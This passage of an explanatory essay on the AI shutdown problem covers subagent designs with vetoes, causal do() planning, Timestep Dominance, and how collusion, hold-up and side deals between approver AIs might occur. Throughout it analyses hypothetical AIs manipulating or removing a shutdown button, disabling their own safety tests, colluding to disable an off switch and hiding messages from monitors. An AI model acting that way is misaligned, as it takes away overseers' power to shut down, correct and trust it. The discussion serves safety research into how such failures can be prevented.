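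This leaves two faults. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the button takes a little effort. The agent won't make that effort, because the correction cancels any loss to the agent if people press the button and the machinery keeps running.

The other fault appears in a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails, so that the button stays up only after heads. Since the agent evaluates its plans as if the button will stay up, it values building the arm at 10. In effect, it treats pressing the button after bad news as a way of preventing the bad news. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix this fault, but considered the machinery fault harder.

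### How the two subagents work

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* keeps the two actions with a button press between them. It assumes that the designers already have two utility functions, *u*₁, which rewards work, and *u*₂, which rewards shutdown, and it assigns a subagent to maximise each. The subagents both make and approve the plans, so there is no separate planner. If either subagent vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action, here the null action. The proposal also assumes that both subagents reason very well and can make binding contracts with each other.

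Each subagent plans as if the position of the button were already fixed:

- The work subagent maximises E[*u*₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[*u*₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

The *do* operation comes from the mathematical study of cause and effect. A silent fire alarm is some evidence that there is no fire, but not if it is silent because you cut its wire. Like cutting the wire, the *do* operation disconnects the button's position from all its causes in the model. It then sets the position directly and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

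This fixes the problem in the coin-toss example. Under ordinary conditioning, an unpressed button is evidence of heads once the arm is in place. Under do(button = unpressed), the coin is still as likely to land tails as heads, and the arm fails to work. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and any resources spent building it are wasted.

Taylor had already used the same operation in her 2016 method, *causal indifference*. As Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it in *Human Control*, a single agent evaluates its utility under an intervention on the instruction that people give. They say it improves on utility indifference because the agent prepares to follow a shutdown instruction and avoids building helpers that would ignore one. The 2024 design adds separate subagents and gives each a veto.

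### A bet on the button

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents will bet all their influence on whether the button will be pressed. The work subagent assumes the button will stay up, so it loses nothing, by its own calculation, if it promises the shutdown subagent full control of the AI should the button go down. In return, it asks for full control if the button stays up. The shutdown subagent assumes the button will go down, so it expects to lose nothing by agreeing. Once people have pressed the button or left it alone, the subagent that was right takes over, and the AI either shuts down or works as people intended.

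A commenter asked whether the subagents need complete certainty or only 99.99 per cent. For the bet itself, near-certainty is usually enough. The work subagent would give up control in one case out of 10,000 and gain it in the other 9,999, so it would refuse only if it valued control in the rare case more than 9,999 times as highly as control in the others.

The subagents also need to agree on what counts as a press. Suppose somebody pushes the button but a broken wire stops the signal. If the shutdown subagent counts the physical push and the work subagent counts only the signal, each will conclude that its own objective applies. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* leaves open both this problem and how to make the subagents' idea of a press match that of the people using the button.

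### What the veto protects

The first action comes before anyone knows the outcome of the bet, so both subagents must consent to it. It must therefore be at least as good as the default under *u*₁ with the button up and under *u*₂ with the button down. The design uses this requirement to address the machinery fault. Suppose the subagents value the options on the building site as follows.

| First action | Work subagent expects | Shutdown subagent expects | Result |
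|---|---|---|---|
| Default: build nothing | 0 | 0 | follows any veto |
| Use machinery that ignores the button | 10 | −20 | blocked |
| Use machinery that obeys the button | 9 | 0 | passes |

An agent with utility indifference would use the machinery that ignores the button, since 10 is more than 9. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the two columns might do the same. With 99 per cent of the weight on work, the disobedient machinery scores 9.7 and the obedient machinery 8.91. Wentworth and Lorell want to give most of the bargaining power to the work subagent, so that the AI does something useful. The veto lets them do that while keeping the shutdown function from falling below its default value.

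But the veto doesn't protect the button. A commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would object to removing it, and the reply confirmed that it wouldn't. That subagent assumes the button will be pressed whatever happens, so it sees no harm in removing it. Its job is to block actions such as creating a successor that pursues *u*₁ alone. The hope is that the work subagent will leave the button in place because it assumes the button won't be pressed and therefore sees no threat in it.

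Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the design would also give the AI no particular reason to care if an action had the side effect of killing the operators who might press the button. Concern for the operators would have to come from *u*₁ or *u*₂.

### Why neither subagent wants to move the button

Each subagent plans as if nothing could affect the button's position, so neither should use any resources to affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this claim than of the other two. A commenter tried to refute it with a hypothetical case in which somebody else has entered a lottery on the AI's behalf. The prize is a large supply of paperclips, which the work subagent wants, and winning also makes the AI harder to shut down. The commenter thought both subagents would agree in advance to keep the button up after a win.

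A numerical version has three equally likely scenarios. In scenario A people press the button, and in scenario B they don't. Both subagents score 0 in each of these. In scenario C the AI controls the button, the work subagent scores 6, and the shutdown subagent scores −6. The subagents have to decide beforehand whether the AI should press the button in scenario C.

| Method and subagent | AI presses in C | AI doesn't press in C |
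|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning, work subagent | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary conditioning, shutdown subagent | −3 | 0 |
| do(), work subagent | 2 | 2 |
| do(), shutdown subagent | −2 | −2 |

Under ordinary conditioning, the work subagent averages over the scenarios in which the button is up, and the shutdown subagent averages over those in which it is down. Not pressing the button moves scenario C from the shutdown subagent's average to the work subagent's. Both averages rise by 3, so the subagents agree to control the button. Under do(), fixing the button's position doesn't change how likely each scenario is, so each subagent averages over all three scenarios and pressing the button changes neither average.

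The reply made this point, and the commenter agreed that the calculation had used ordinary conditioning. The counterexample therefore rules out a simpler version of the design, in which each subagent just conditions on a different button position, but not the design itself.

The commenter also worried that the subagents might lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could reach it. Both subagents have bet everything on the button's position, so both want an accurate reading of it. They aren't afraid that people will press the button, but they are afraid that someone will cut a wire or block the camera. Elsewhere in the discussion, a reply argued that the AI would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate. That doesn't rule out the vault, because the AI could still read the button accurately while people were unable to press it.

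The subagents also have no reason to tell people what they would need to know before deciding whether to press. Carey and Everitt find this gap in causal indifference. They define an agent as *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it shuts down whenever a person asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, which means asking for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them.
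- It is cautious, so that shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably does the person no harm on average. The caution condition stops an agent from making itself indispensable, as the planner at the reservoir did when it removed a gate halfway through the repair.

The bet between the subagents is meant to ensure obedience, and the shutdown subagent's veto is meant to ensure caution, with *u*₂ standing in for the person's own utility. Nothing in the design is meant to ensure vigilance. A person who doesn't know what the AI is doing may never press the button, and then the AI's willingness to obey every press would not make it safer.

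### The cost of ignoring what moves the button

Taylor pointed out that the AI could lose money to outsiders who know that pressing a button makes it go down. Suppose people press the button half the time and it always works. An outsider offers a ticket that pays 10 if the button's position doesn't match what people did. The ticket never pays, but the work subagent expects the button to stay up even if people press it, and the shutdown subagent expects it to go down even if they don't. Each therefore expects a mismatch half the time and values the ticket at 5. If both have a use for money, they will agree to pay 4 for it.

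A reply to Taylor argued that this doesn't necessarily rule the design out, since a corrigible agent will probably be inefficient in some way. It also suggested adding another subagent that uses the ordinary model of the world and cares only about making money from the AI's internal bets. Its trades would correct the AI's odds. However, a trader with money on the button's real position can profit by moving the button, and it is an open question whether adding this subagent would bring back a reason to influence it.

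Outsiders might also be able to get the AI to manipulate the button. Wentworth and Lorell mention that bets with agents who use ordinary models could create a reason for manipulation. A simple payment might be enough. For example, someone who profits from keeping the AI on could pay it to distract the operators. The subagents assume that the distraction won't affect the button, but they still expect the AI to receive the money. Both could therefore approve the plan without wanting its effect on the button.

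Other commenters objected to the false assumption itself. One argued that MIRI's problem asked for a corrigible agent that doesn't act on false beliefs. Soares and colleagues had noted a similar drawback in Armstrong's version of utility indifference, which avoids the machinery fault but leads agents to take bad gambles, as if their beliefs were wrong. Another commenter feared that a mistake about shutdown could distort a subagent's other beliefs. One answer is that the do operation applies to planning, so a subagent can believe the truth about the button and still choose its actions using the altered model. An engineer would then have to make sure that a clever subagent keeps planning with a model it knows to be wrong.

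This kind of planning also has trouble when other systems predict the AI by simulating it. The do operation sets the state of one button, but the simulation contains a copy of that button that still responds to people. The suggested remedy is to apply the do operation to the copies as well.

### Getting the shutdown subagent to agree

So far the shutdown subagent has accepted the obedient machinery, which left it exactly as well off as it was under the default. If the machinery took an hour to stop safely, and *u*₂ subtracted 0.5 for that hour, the subagent would veto the whole building. An AI that does nothing already comes close to satisfying this *u*₂. The designers therefore need a *u*₂ that lets some plans score higher than the default, and Wentworth and Lorell don't say how to write one.

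It is hard even to say what *u*₂ should reward, because an abrupt halt can be dangerous. If the order to shut down comes while the AI is putting up a building, taking down everything it has started would keep parts of the AI active for hours or days, as Soares and colleagues note.

One commenter suggested giving the AI the additional option of doing nothing and awarding the shutdown subagent 1 point. The work subagent could then propose a coin toss between the building, worth −0.5 to the shutdown subagent, and the bonus, worth +1. The shutdown subagent would accept because the toss has an expected value of 0.25. But the points don't make anyone safer. With a 1-point bonus, the shutdown subagent would accept an even toss that risked any real loss up to 1, and a larger bonus would lead it to accept a larger loss.

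Another objection is that the design can block worthwhile long-term investments. Suppose the default gives the AI 0 at every step, while an action called Invest gives it −1 at the first step and 10 at every later one. If an early shutdown is unlikely, people will usually want the AI to invest. But a subagent that is certain of a shutdown before the second step expects only the loss of 1, so it would veto Invest.

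The reply was that these figures belong to *u*₁. The shutdown subagent has its own utility function, *u*₂, which may assign no cost to the first step. This answers the example but makes the choice of *u*₂ matter more. If *u*₂ ignores spending, the subagent will allow the AI to invest, but also to use up money or materials that people would need after a shutdown. The subagent will block both if *u*₂ counts every expense.

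### One agent with two tests

A commenter proposed replacing the subagents with a single agent that tests its own actions against both utility functions. Under the same do() assumptions, the agent behaves as if it had made the bet, without needing a contract. A plan to work whatever happens fails the test for *u*₂, and a plan to shut down whatever happens gets no work done. A plan to work if the button is up and shut down if it is down passes both tests.

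This version is simpler because designers don't have to build a system for negotiation and contracts. It also removes the risk that one subagent is much cleverer than the other or knows things the other doesn't. But the commenter found that both versions give the AI an incentive to do better on one function by deleting the other or disabling the test.

In the version with two subagents, each gains if the other disappears before the button's position is known. Under the rules, the other would veto its own removal. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents stay within the rules, and list the danger that one breaks out among the problems they don't solve. The bet limits this gain. Each subagent already expects full control after the button press, so removing the other helps only with the first action. On the building site, it would raise the work subagent's expectation from 9 to 10.

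The single agent has the same incentive, and no second agent opposes it. If it searches for the plan with the highest *u*₁ that passes a test on *u*₂, the test is an obstacle to its search. Soares and colleagues object to building such agents because an agent with an incentive to get round a safeguard will keep looking for ways to do so, and they argue that running such a search is dangerous even if its designers expect it to fail. With two subagents, at least one has an incentive to make the test work, but this helps only if the shutdown subagent is clever enough to notice an attack.

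The two versions might behave alike outwardly. One reply in the discussion applied the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* to the design and suggested that two subagents that bargain well would act like a single maximiser of expected utility. This maximiser would appear to assign a probability to the button press, but that probability would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power rather than how likely people are to press the button.

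### Several chances to press, and more than one instruction

The basic design covers a single opportunity to press the button. One commenter imagined a successor that checks the button only in the first round. If nobody has pressed it by then, the successor pursues *u*₁ forever and eventually destroys the button. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button will be pressed in the first round, so it has no reason to object.

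Wentworth and Lorell's extension to many rounds would block this successor. The extension has one subagent for each round in which people might first press the button, and one more for the case in which they never do, so a hundred possible rounds require 101 subagents. The subagent for the fifth round assumes that the button stays up for four rounds and then goes down. It would veto the successor because it would expect the successor to ignore that press.

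The same idea could cover other instructions, with a subagent for each sequence that people might give. Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 1,024 sequences. The objection that many approvers make a veto nearly certain concerns this case. One reply was that subagents for neighbouring moments have nearly the same objective, so their refusals aren't independent and adding more of them doesn't do much harm. The objector accepted this for the timing of a shutdown but not for varied requests, such as building a fusion plant, baking a chocolate cake or starting a pottery company.

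The design also requires every successor, and every successor's successor, to obey the button. Even if each would obey it when acting alone, a group of them may not. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study agents that can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch themselves off. In their example, two countries each have an AI that responds to cyber threats. If the other AI is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting 4, so each AI waits. If both are on and both wait, each gets 6. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting, so both acting without approval is also stable.

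Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents which defer to people individually will also defer as a group if the utilities of their actions add up. If the utilities depart even slightly from addition, the group may not defer. In one of their cases, an agent waits for approval as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits. If acting together with another agent brings an extra 0.15, the action is worth 0.55 once the other agent acts, and the first agent stops waiting.

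The agents in the cyber example have no vetoes. Within one AI, giving each subagent a veto removes the problem, because neither can act alone. It does not prevent the problem among separate AIs, or among successors that have no veto over one another.

### Incomplete preferences and a weaker rule

Using two subagents is one way to avoid a general obstacle. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a similar informal argument. Take two outcomes with the button unpressed, A1 and the better A2, and one outcome B with the button pressed. A useful agent will give something up to get from A1 to A2. An agent that leaves the button alone won't give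 anything up to move between A1 and B, or between A2 and B, in either direction. If it were indifferent in both cases, it would also have to be indifferent between A1 and A2. But it prefers A2, so its preferences must be incomplete, like those of the committees in *Why Subagents?*.

An agent with incomplete preferences can still gain by committing to manipulate the button. Suppose it expects A1 and A2 with a probability of 25 per cent each, and B with a probability of 50 per cent. It could commit to pressing the button whenever A1 would have happened, and to preventing half of the presses that would have led to B, getting A2 instead. A2 and B would then each have a probability of 50 per cent. The agent counts this as an improvement because A2 has replaced A1 and the chance of a press is unchanged, even though people's choices no longer decide when the button is pressed.

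In Wentworth and Lorell's design, the do operation removes the gain from this deal. The work subagent assumes that the button stays up whatever the AI does, so it doesn't expect to avoid A1 by having the button pressed in the A1 cases. The shutdown subagent likewise sees no gain in preventing a press. Neither subagent loses anything by their bet, so any further deal would have to offer them something more than the bet does.

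Thornley's proposal uses no vetoes. It trains an agent to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, and then to follow a rule called *Timestep Dominance*. Under this rule, the agent rejects an option if another is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for some. A comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* defends this approach with an example. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 1 at the first step and 2 at the second. If it blocks the button, it gets 0 and then 2, but is more likely to reach the second step.

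| Option | Total if shutdown follows the first step | Total if shutdown follows the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 |

Leaving the button alone is better in both columns, so the agent leaves it alone, however much longer blocking it would keep the agent running. The agent behaves roughly as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down, which is also what the do operation achieves. According to the comment, deals of the kind just described wouldn't undo this, because they can only fill gaps in the agent's preferences, not reverse existing ones.

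Timestep Dominance resembles a panel with one approver for each time of shutdown, but it is much more permissive than a veto. A plan that leaves one approver worse off than the default can still pass, as long as no alternative is at least as good for every approver. An approver who expects an early shutdown and counts the loss of 1 would veto Invest, but under Timestep Dominance the agent may choose it, because Invest does better than the default if shutdown comes late.

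The argument for Timestep Dominance depends on the assumption that resisting shutdown always uses time, energy, computing power or something else that the agent could have used for its goal. That assumption is doubtful when resistance is a by-product of good work. Another commenter on *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an AI that works to make money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The stipend makes the owner richer and adds a reason never to press the button. If it starts at once, there may be no alternative that does as well for every shutdown time, so Timestep Dominance would allow the plan. The two subagents might approve it too, since it serves *u*₁ and need not make a shutdown any worse under *u*₂.

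## Arguments about deals and threats between approvers

The guarantees so far assume that approvers judge each plan on its own and answer honestly. But approvers clever enough to judge complicated plans may also be able to bargain. They could trade favours, sell their consent or threaten to withhold it, and a panel chosen for its members' opposed objectives might end up acting as a group.

### What opposed approvers can trade

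Two approvers with exactly opposed objectives and the same beliefs have nothing to trade, because whatever one gains from a deal, the other loses. Approvers whose objectives only partly conflict can trade if they care most about different things.

Suppose the lake's summer and winter levels are decided separately. The approver who wants high water cares mostly about summer, when people go boating, and the one who wants low water cares mostly about winter, when floods come.

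| Plan | High-water approver gains | Low-water approver gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the summer level by 1 metre | 3 | −1 | blocked |
| Lower the winter level by 1 metre | −1 | 3 | blocked |
| Do both | 2 | 2 | passes |

Each approver gives way on the season it cares less about, and both benefit from the deal. People who want a steady level all year lose in both seasons. The panel never guaranteed these people anything, but the approvers' disagreement happened to protect them as long as the approvers voted on each change separately.

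Suppose the approvers can also pay each other in something they value equally, such as computing time. In the original example, draining the lake left the high-water approver with 5 and the low-water approver with 35. If the low-water approver pays the high-water approver 15, each ends up with 20, which is more than the 18.8 each expects from the repair, so they will agree to drain the lake. With payments, the panel can approve any plan that raises the total of its members' utilities, and the veto no longer blocks plans in which one side's large gain outweighs the other's loss.

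People who share the high-water approver's tastes but get none of the payment can now lose from an approved plan. Residents who care only about the dam still don't lose, because their gain is half the sum of the approvers' gains, and a payment from one approver to the other cancels out of that sum. A payment from outside doesn't cancel, so it can get a plan approved that harms these residents. If a contractor's plan makes the dam one percentage point more likely to fail, the residents and each approver lose 1.2. The contractor can pay each approver 2, and both will accept.

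### Contracts over future choices

Approvers who face a series of decisions can get a similar result without payments. *Why Subagents?* had argued that a committee with vetoes can keep its incomplete preferences without wasting anything. An objection later convinced Wentworth that he had overlooked contracts, and he and Lorell set out the revised argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem had given them a practical reason to return to the subject.

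In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David will get three chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract to give up these two vetoes.

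Whether the contract is worth signing depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they start with cheese and every offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. The table shows the chance of ending with each topping, and what each of them expects. (They have a 0.8 per cent chance of still having cheese in every case.)

| Contract | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David expects | John expects |
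|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 48.8% | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 5.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 48.8% | 3.128 | 2.960 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 5.6% | 29.6% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| John gives up his, and David gives up his with probability 7/9 | 5.6% | 28.0% | 16.8% | 48.8% | 3.072 | 3.072 |

John won't give up his veto alone, but he and David both gain if they both give up their vetoes. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common, David could lose from this plain exchange. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a lottery, drawn when the contract is signed, that keeps the chance of anchovy unchanged. Compared with having no contract, the only change in the last row is that 4.8 per cent of outcomes move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

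After the draw, the pair acts like one agent with one utility function. If David has given up his veto, that agent ranks the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he has kept it, the order is the same except that pepperoni and anchovy tie.

Some systems prefer B to A but have no preference between either of them and a third option C. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any such system can always do better by its own standards if it fills in the missing preferences at random, in the right proportions. A system without such a gap already acts as if it maximised a utility function. They conclude that contracts between the members of a committee with vetoes will lead it to a single utility function unless the bargaining breaks down.

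If approvers can make contracts with each other, a plan that one of them dislikes may still pass, because that approver may have promised not to veto it. No approver signs a contract it expects to lose from, so the people the panel protects still don't lose on average over the whole contract, but they can lose from a particular plan.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it. John and David consider only the current swap when they trade, but plan ahead when they sign the contract. This difference would make sense if a designer or a training process fixed their preferences beforehand. If they planned ahead throughout, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on what they could later trade it for, and the contract would have to adapt as those values changed. They might also expect different offers. No lottery may then suit both, although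 they could bet on their disagreement.

### Can incomplete preferences last?

Sami Petersen, who has worked out a decision rule for agents with incomplete preferences, disputes that the conclusion holds for a single agent. An agent that follows his rule compares whole sequences of actions in advance and never picks one if it prefers another that is available, so no other available sequence would predictably leave it better off by its own standards. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer, rather than one that imaginary subagents would negotiate.

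He also gave an example of a gap that lasts. Suppose every outcome has two labels. The agent can compare two outcomes only if they have the same first label, in which case it prefers the one with the higher second label. For an agent with a shutdown button, the first label could be whether people press the button, and the second could be how well the job goes. The agent finds the best available outcome with the button pressed and the best with it unpressed, and discards the rest. It never forms a preference between those two, however long it deliberates.

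The other side in this exchange cared more about what the agent does than about what it prefers. It was unclear whether a very capable agent that followed Petersen's rule would leave the button alone. Petersen's results made him optimistic, but he had not yet combined the rule with Thornley's other requirements. He agreed that his rule allows an arbitrary choice between the button being pressed and unpressed, and that this isn't what a shutdownable agent needs.

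Even if Petersen is right, his reply helps the single-agent variant more than the panel, because separate approvers have complete preferences of their own and each can strictly prefer a contract. Designers who use a panel therefore have to either prevent the approvers from making contracts or make the contracts hard to keep.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* that people can use several very capable AI systems to check one another. He objects to the common assumption that such systems will inevitably cooperate against their users. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion fragile:

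- A large number of systems would have to take part.
- Collusion fails unless it is complete.
- The systems differ, for example in their histories or because they have adversarial objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
- They make single decisions, not a series of moves, and can observe little of what the others do.
- They don't share knowledge of the facts that matter for strategy.

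The argument is that these conditions suit ordinary engineering. For example, designers who want reliable answers already have a reason to ask several different systems for competing proposals.

A unanimity rule meets the second condition well, since a single honest refusal defeats a plot to pass a harmful plan. If each of 20 approvers independently has a 95 per cent chance of joining the plot, the chance that all of them join is only about 36 per cent. But if the approvers are copies of one model, they may all join or all refuse, in which case adding more approvers hardly helps. The rule also does nothing against an approver that wants to block plans, because any approver can block a plan alone.

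Approvers find it harder to return favours if they vote only once. An approver that accepts a drained lake this year in exchange for a full one next year needs to know that the other approver will still be there and will remember the deal. Designers could make such deals harder by replacing the approvers after each vote. This can't prevent every trade, because one plan can contain both halves of a bargain, as the plan for summer and winter levels did.

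**The objection from shared interests.** A commenter on Drexler's proposal gave what he called the standard argument against it. If 20 entities are much smarter than you and would all do better by cooperating, it is rash to assume you can set things up so they won't. They may not even need to talk, because each could simulate the range of agents it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them would do the same. Humans couldn't take part in this kind of cooperation because they can't model the AIs well enough.

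Drexler answered that rejecting a promising approach requires explicit assumptions and something like a theorem, and that remarks about generic "smart entities" don't amount to one. He thinks the objection treats every capable system as a mind with long-term goals, when a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without being such an agent. This answer helps little with a panel of approvers, which have utility functions by definition, though designers can still choose approvers whose utility functions cover only a narrow task.

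The discussion then considered two AIs that each want to control the world, when people can switch both off. Each AI values control at 1, and values defeat and being switched off at 0. If they work together to disable the switch and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, so both want to cooperate against the people despite their opposed goals.

Exact opposition removes this motive. If victory is worth 1 to an AI, its rival's victory −1 and being switched off 0, then the coin toss is worth 0, the same as being switched off. One critic thought that giving AIs exactly opposed goals would require far more control over those goals than current training methods allow. Someone replied that it is easy to reverse a utility function, so that a system minimises what it used to maximise, but others disputed this. Another participant noted that one AI might also side with people against the other.

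Approvers with exactly opposed objectives can't gain by colluding, but they also deadlock. Useful plans pass only if the approvers share some interest, such as the dam, and that interest can also give them a reason to act together against the people in charge. For example, if both approvers expect to look after the dam better than people would, both may accept a plan that makes the panel impossible to replace.

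One participant, broadly persuaded by Drexler, took a middle position. He expected that two highly capable AIs in an unrestricted game would almost certainly collude, but thought that a large and carefully designed group could make collusion very unlikely. He also favoured giving AIs jobs in which their cleverness can affect how fast a program runs but not whether its answer is correct. In a search for a proof, for example, an AI can suggest where to look, and a simple program can check the result. Colluding AIs could then slow the search down but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

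### Hold-up

An approver can also exploit its veto on its own. Economists call it *hold-up* when one party refuses to go ahead with a worthwhile project until the others give it a larger share.

The repair at the reservoir raises each approver's expected utility by 10.8. Suppose the high-water approver commits to vetoing every plan unless the low-water approver pays it 10. If the low-water approver believes this, it expects to gain 0.8 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it pays. The high-water approver gains 20.8. A ban on payments wouldn't solve the problem, because the high-water approver could instead insist on a repair that raises the lake to 30.9 metres, which is barely acceptable to the low-water approver.

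The threat works only if it is credible. Vetoing the repair would leave the high-water approver 10.8 worse off too, so an approver that follows the ordinary acceptance rule would back down. Hold-up is possible only if an approver can bind itself to break that rule. If both approvers bind themselves and make incompatible demands, nobody repairs the dam.

One defence is to accept unfair deals only some of the time. Suppose the low-water approver regards a repair without payment as fair. It can agree to pay the 10 with 51 per cent probability and otherwise refuse. The high-water approver then expects to gain 0.51 × 20.8, or about 10.6, which is less than the 10.8 it would get by asking for nothing. This makes extortion unprofitable, but if the high-water approver tries it anyway, the dam goes unrepaired almost half the time. Approvers who disagree about what is fair may also punish each other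 for offers that the one making them believes are reasonable.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes a way to make such failures less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents bargain so that all of them do better, whatever strategies they started with. Roughly, according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, agents make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. At the reservoir, the approvers could agree that if talks fail, the planner will make a quick patch that cuts the risk of failure from 10 to 5 per cent. Failed talks would then leave each approver with 14 instead of 8. Both would have to make the same demands as before, since they might otherwise demand more once failed talks were less harmful.

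An advantage of this approach is that the approvers needn't agree on what is fair. But DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, may lock in commitments that rule such an agreement out. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports a more hopeful result for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. It constructs strategies that each agent plausibly has its own reason to adopt. If all of them do, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. For a panel, though, transparency also has a drawback, since approvers that can read each other's programs can check that the others will keep a side deal.

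### Fixed shares and silence

Designers could use a fixed rule to divide the gains instead of leaving the division to the approvers. The best-known rule is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the plan with the highest product of the parties' gains over the default. At the reservoir, it picks the repair that leaves the lake at 20 metres, where both gain 10.8. If the planner may propose only that plan, an approver can't get a better one by refusing it or by threatening to veto everything.

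A fixed rule doesn't stop approvers from lying about their utilities. Suppose the low-water approver claims that the null action is worth 12 to it when it is really worth 8. The rule then sets the lake at about 18 metres, and the low-water approver's true gain rises to 12.8. Designers avoid this problem only if they can read an approver's utility function directly instead of having to ask. Approvers can also exchange favours over matters the rule doesn't cover, and make the default worse for each other before the bargaining starts.

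Approvers that can't exchange messages can't negotiate a contract or make an effective threat. But a ban on communication doesn't prevent cooperation between approvers that can predict each other, which is easiest for copies of the same model. Approvers may also be able to signal through their votes or hide messages in any explanations they give. Drexler sees some benefit in letting separate AI components communicate, because their messages tend to expose information that people can inspect. He leaves open how to train systems not to hide other information in those messages.

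Silence would also keep approvers from sharing useful facts, as the two that each knew of a different flaw in the dam needed to do. Designers could let approvers send factual reports through a channel that people monitor, while forbidding offers and promises. The monitors would catch open bargaining, but an approver could still hide a threat in a report if the other approver knew how to read it.

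### How the default sets bargaining power

How much an approver can demand depends on what happens if talks fail. When the default is a harmless null action, an approver can threaten only to withhold an improvement, but a worse default makes its threat stronger.

The clearest example comes from a proposal for an AI that would act for all of humanity. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the parliamentary version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. If they can't agree, the default is a *random dictator*, a delegate picked by lottery who decides everything.

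Thomas Cederborg objects that this default rewards people who want to hurt others. Suppose 99 out of 100 people want similar things, and any of them, as dictator, would give each of the 99 a value of 1. The other person is a fanatic who regards the rest as heretics and, as dictator, would give each of them −100. The default is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of the 99. They would do better to give the fanatic everything and get 0 themselves, as long as he agreed not to hurt them.

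The worse the fanatic would treat the others, the more he can get from them. If he would only give them −10, the default would be worth 0.89 to them, and they would give up at most 11 per cent of the value at stake. He doesn't have to bluff, since he would carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky has agreed that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the default.

Cederborg raised the same objection to a proposal by davidad (David Dalrymple). *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* describes what others have called a gatekeeper AI. People keep a superintelligent system in a box and let out only plans for limited tasks that provably meet their safety requirements. To set the plans' goals, the proposal takes specifications from everyone with a stake in the outcome and looks for the Nash bargaining solution, with a random dictator as the default.

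davidad replied that his dictator would have much less power. He could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence, so he couldn't choose to hurt heretics, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI. This answers the first objection. It also brings the proposal close to unanimous approval, with the absence of superintelligence as the null action.

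Cederborg's second objection is that this default may leave no acceptable plan. Suppose two uncompromising people, Gregg and Jeff, each think an AI has a duty to punish heretics and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Each rejects any plan that improves the lives of the people he condemns, and those people reject any plan that makes their lives worse. So no acceptable plan can improve anyone's life, and two such people among billions are enough to cause this deadlock.

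A commenter replied that most hostile agents will accept a deal that benefits them enough. In his example, nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 cakes. The fanatic gains 1 for each cake he gets and loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone accepts. The result is unfair, but nobody is hurt. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other in ordinary life, which suggests that the gains usually outweigh the hatred.

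Cederborg accepted that many people would take such a deal, but his example requires only one person who won't. The commenter also thought that people like Gregg might change their minds if they knew more and had more time to reflect, and that an AI might find a plan they hadn't considered. He still put the chance that no Pareto improvement exists at about 20 per cent.

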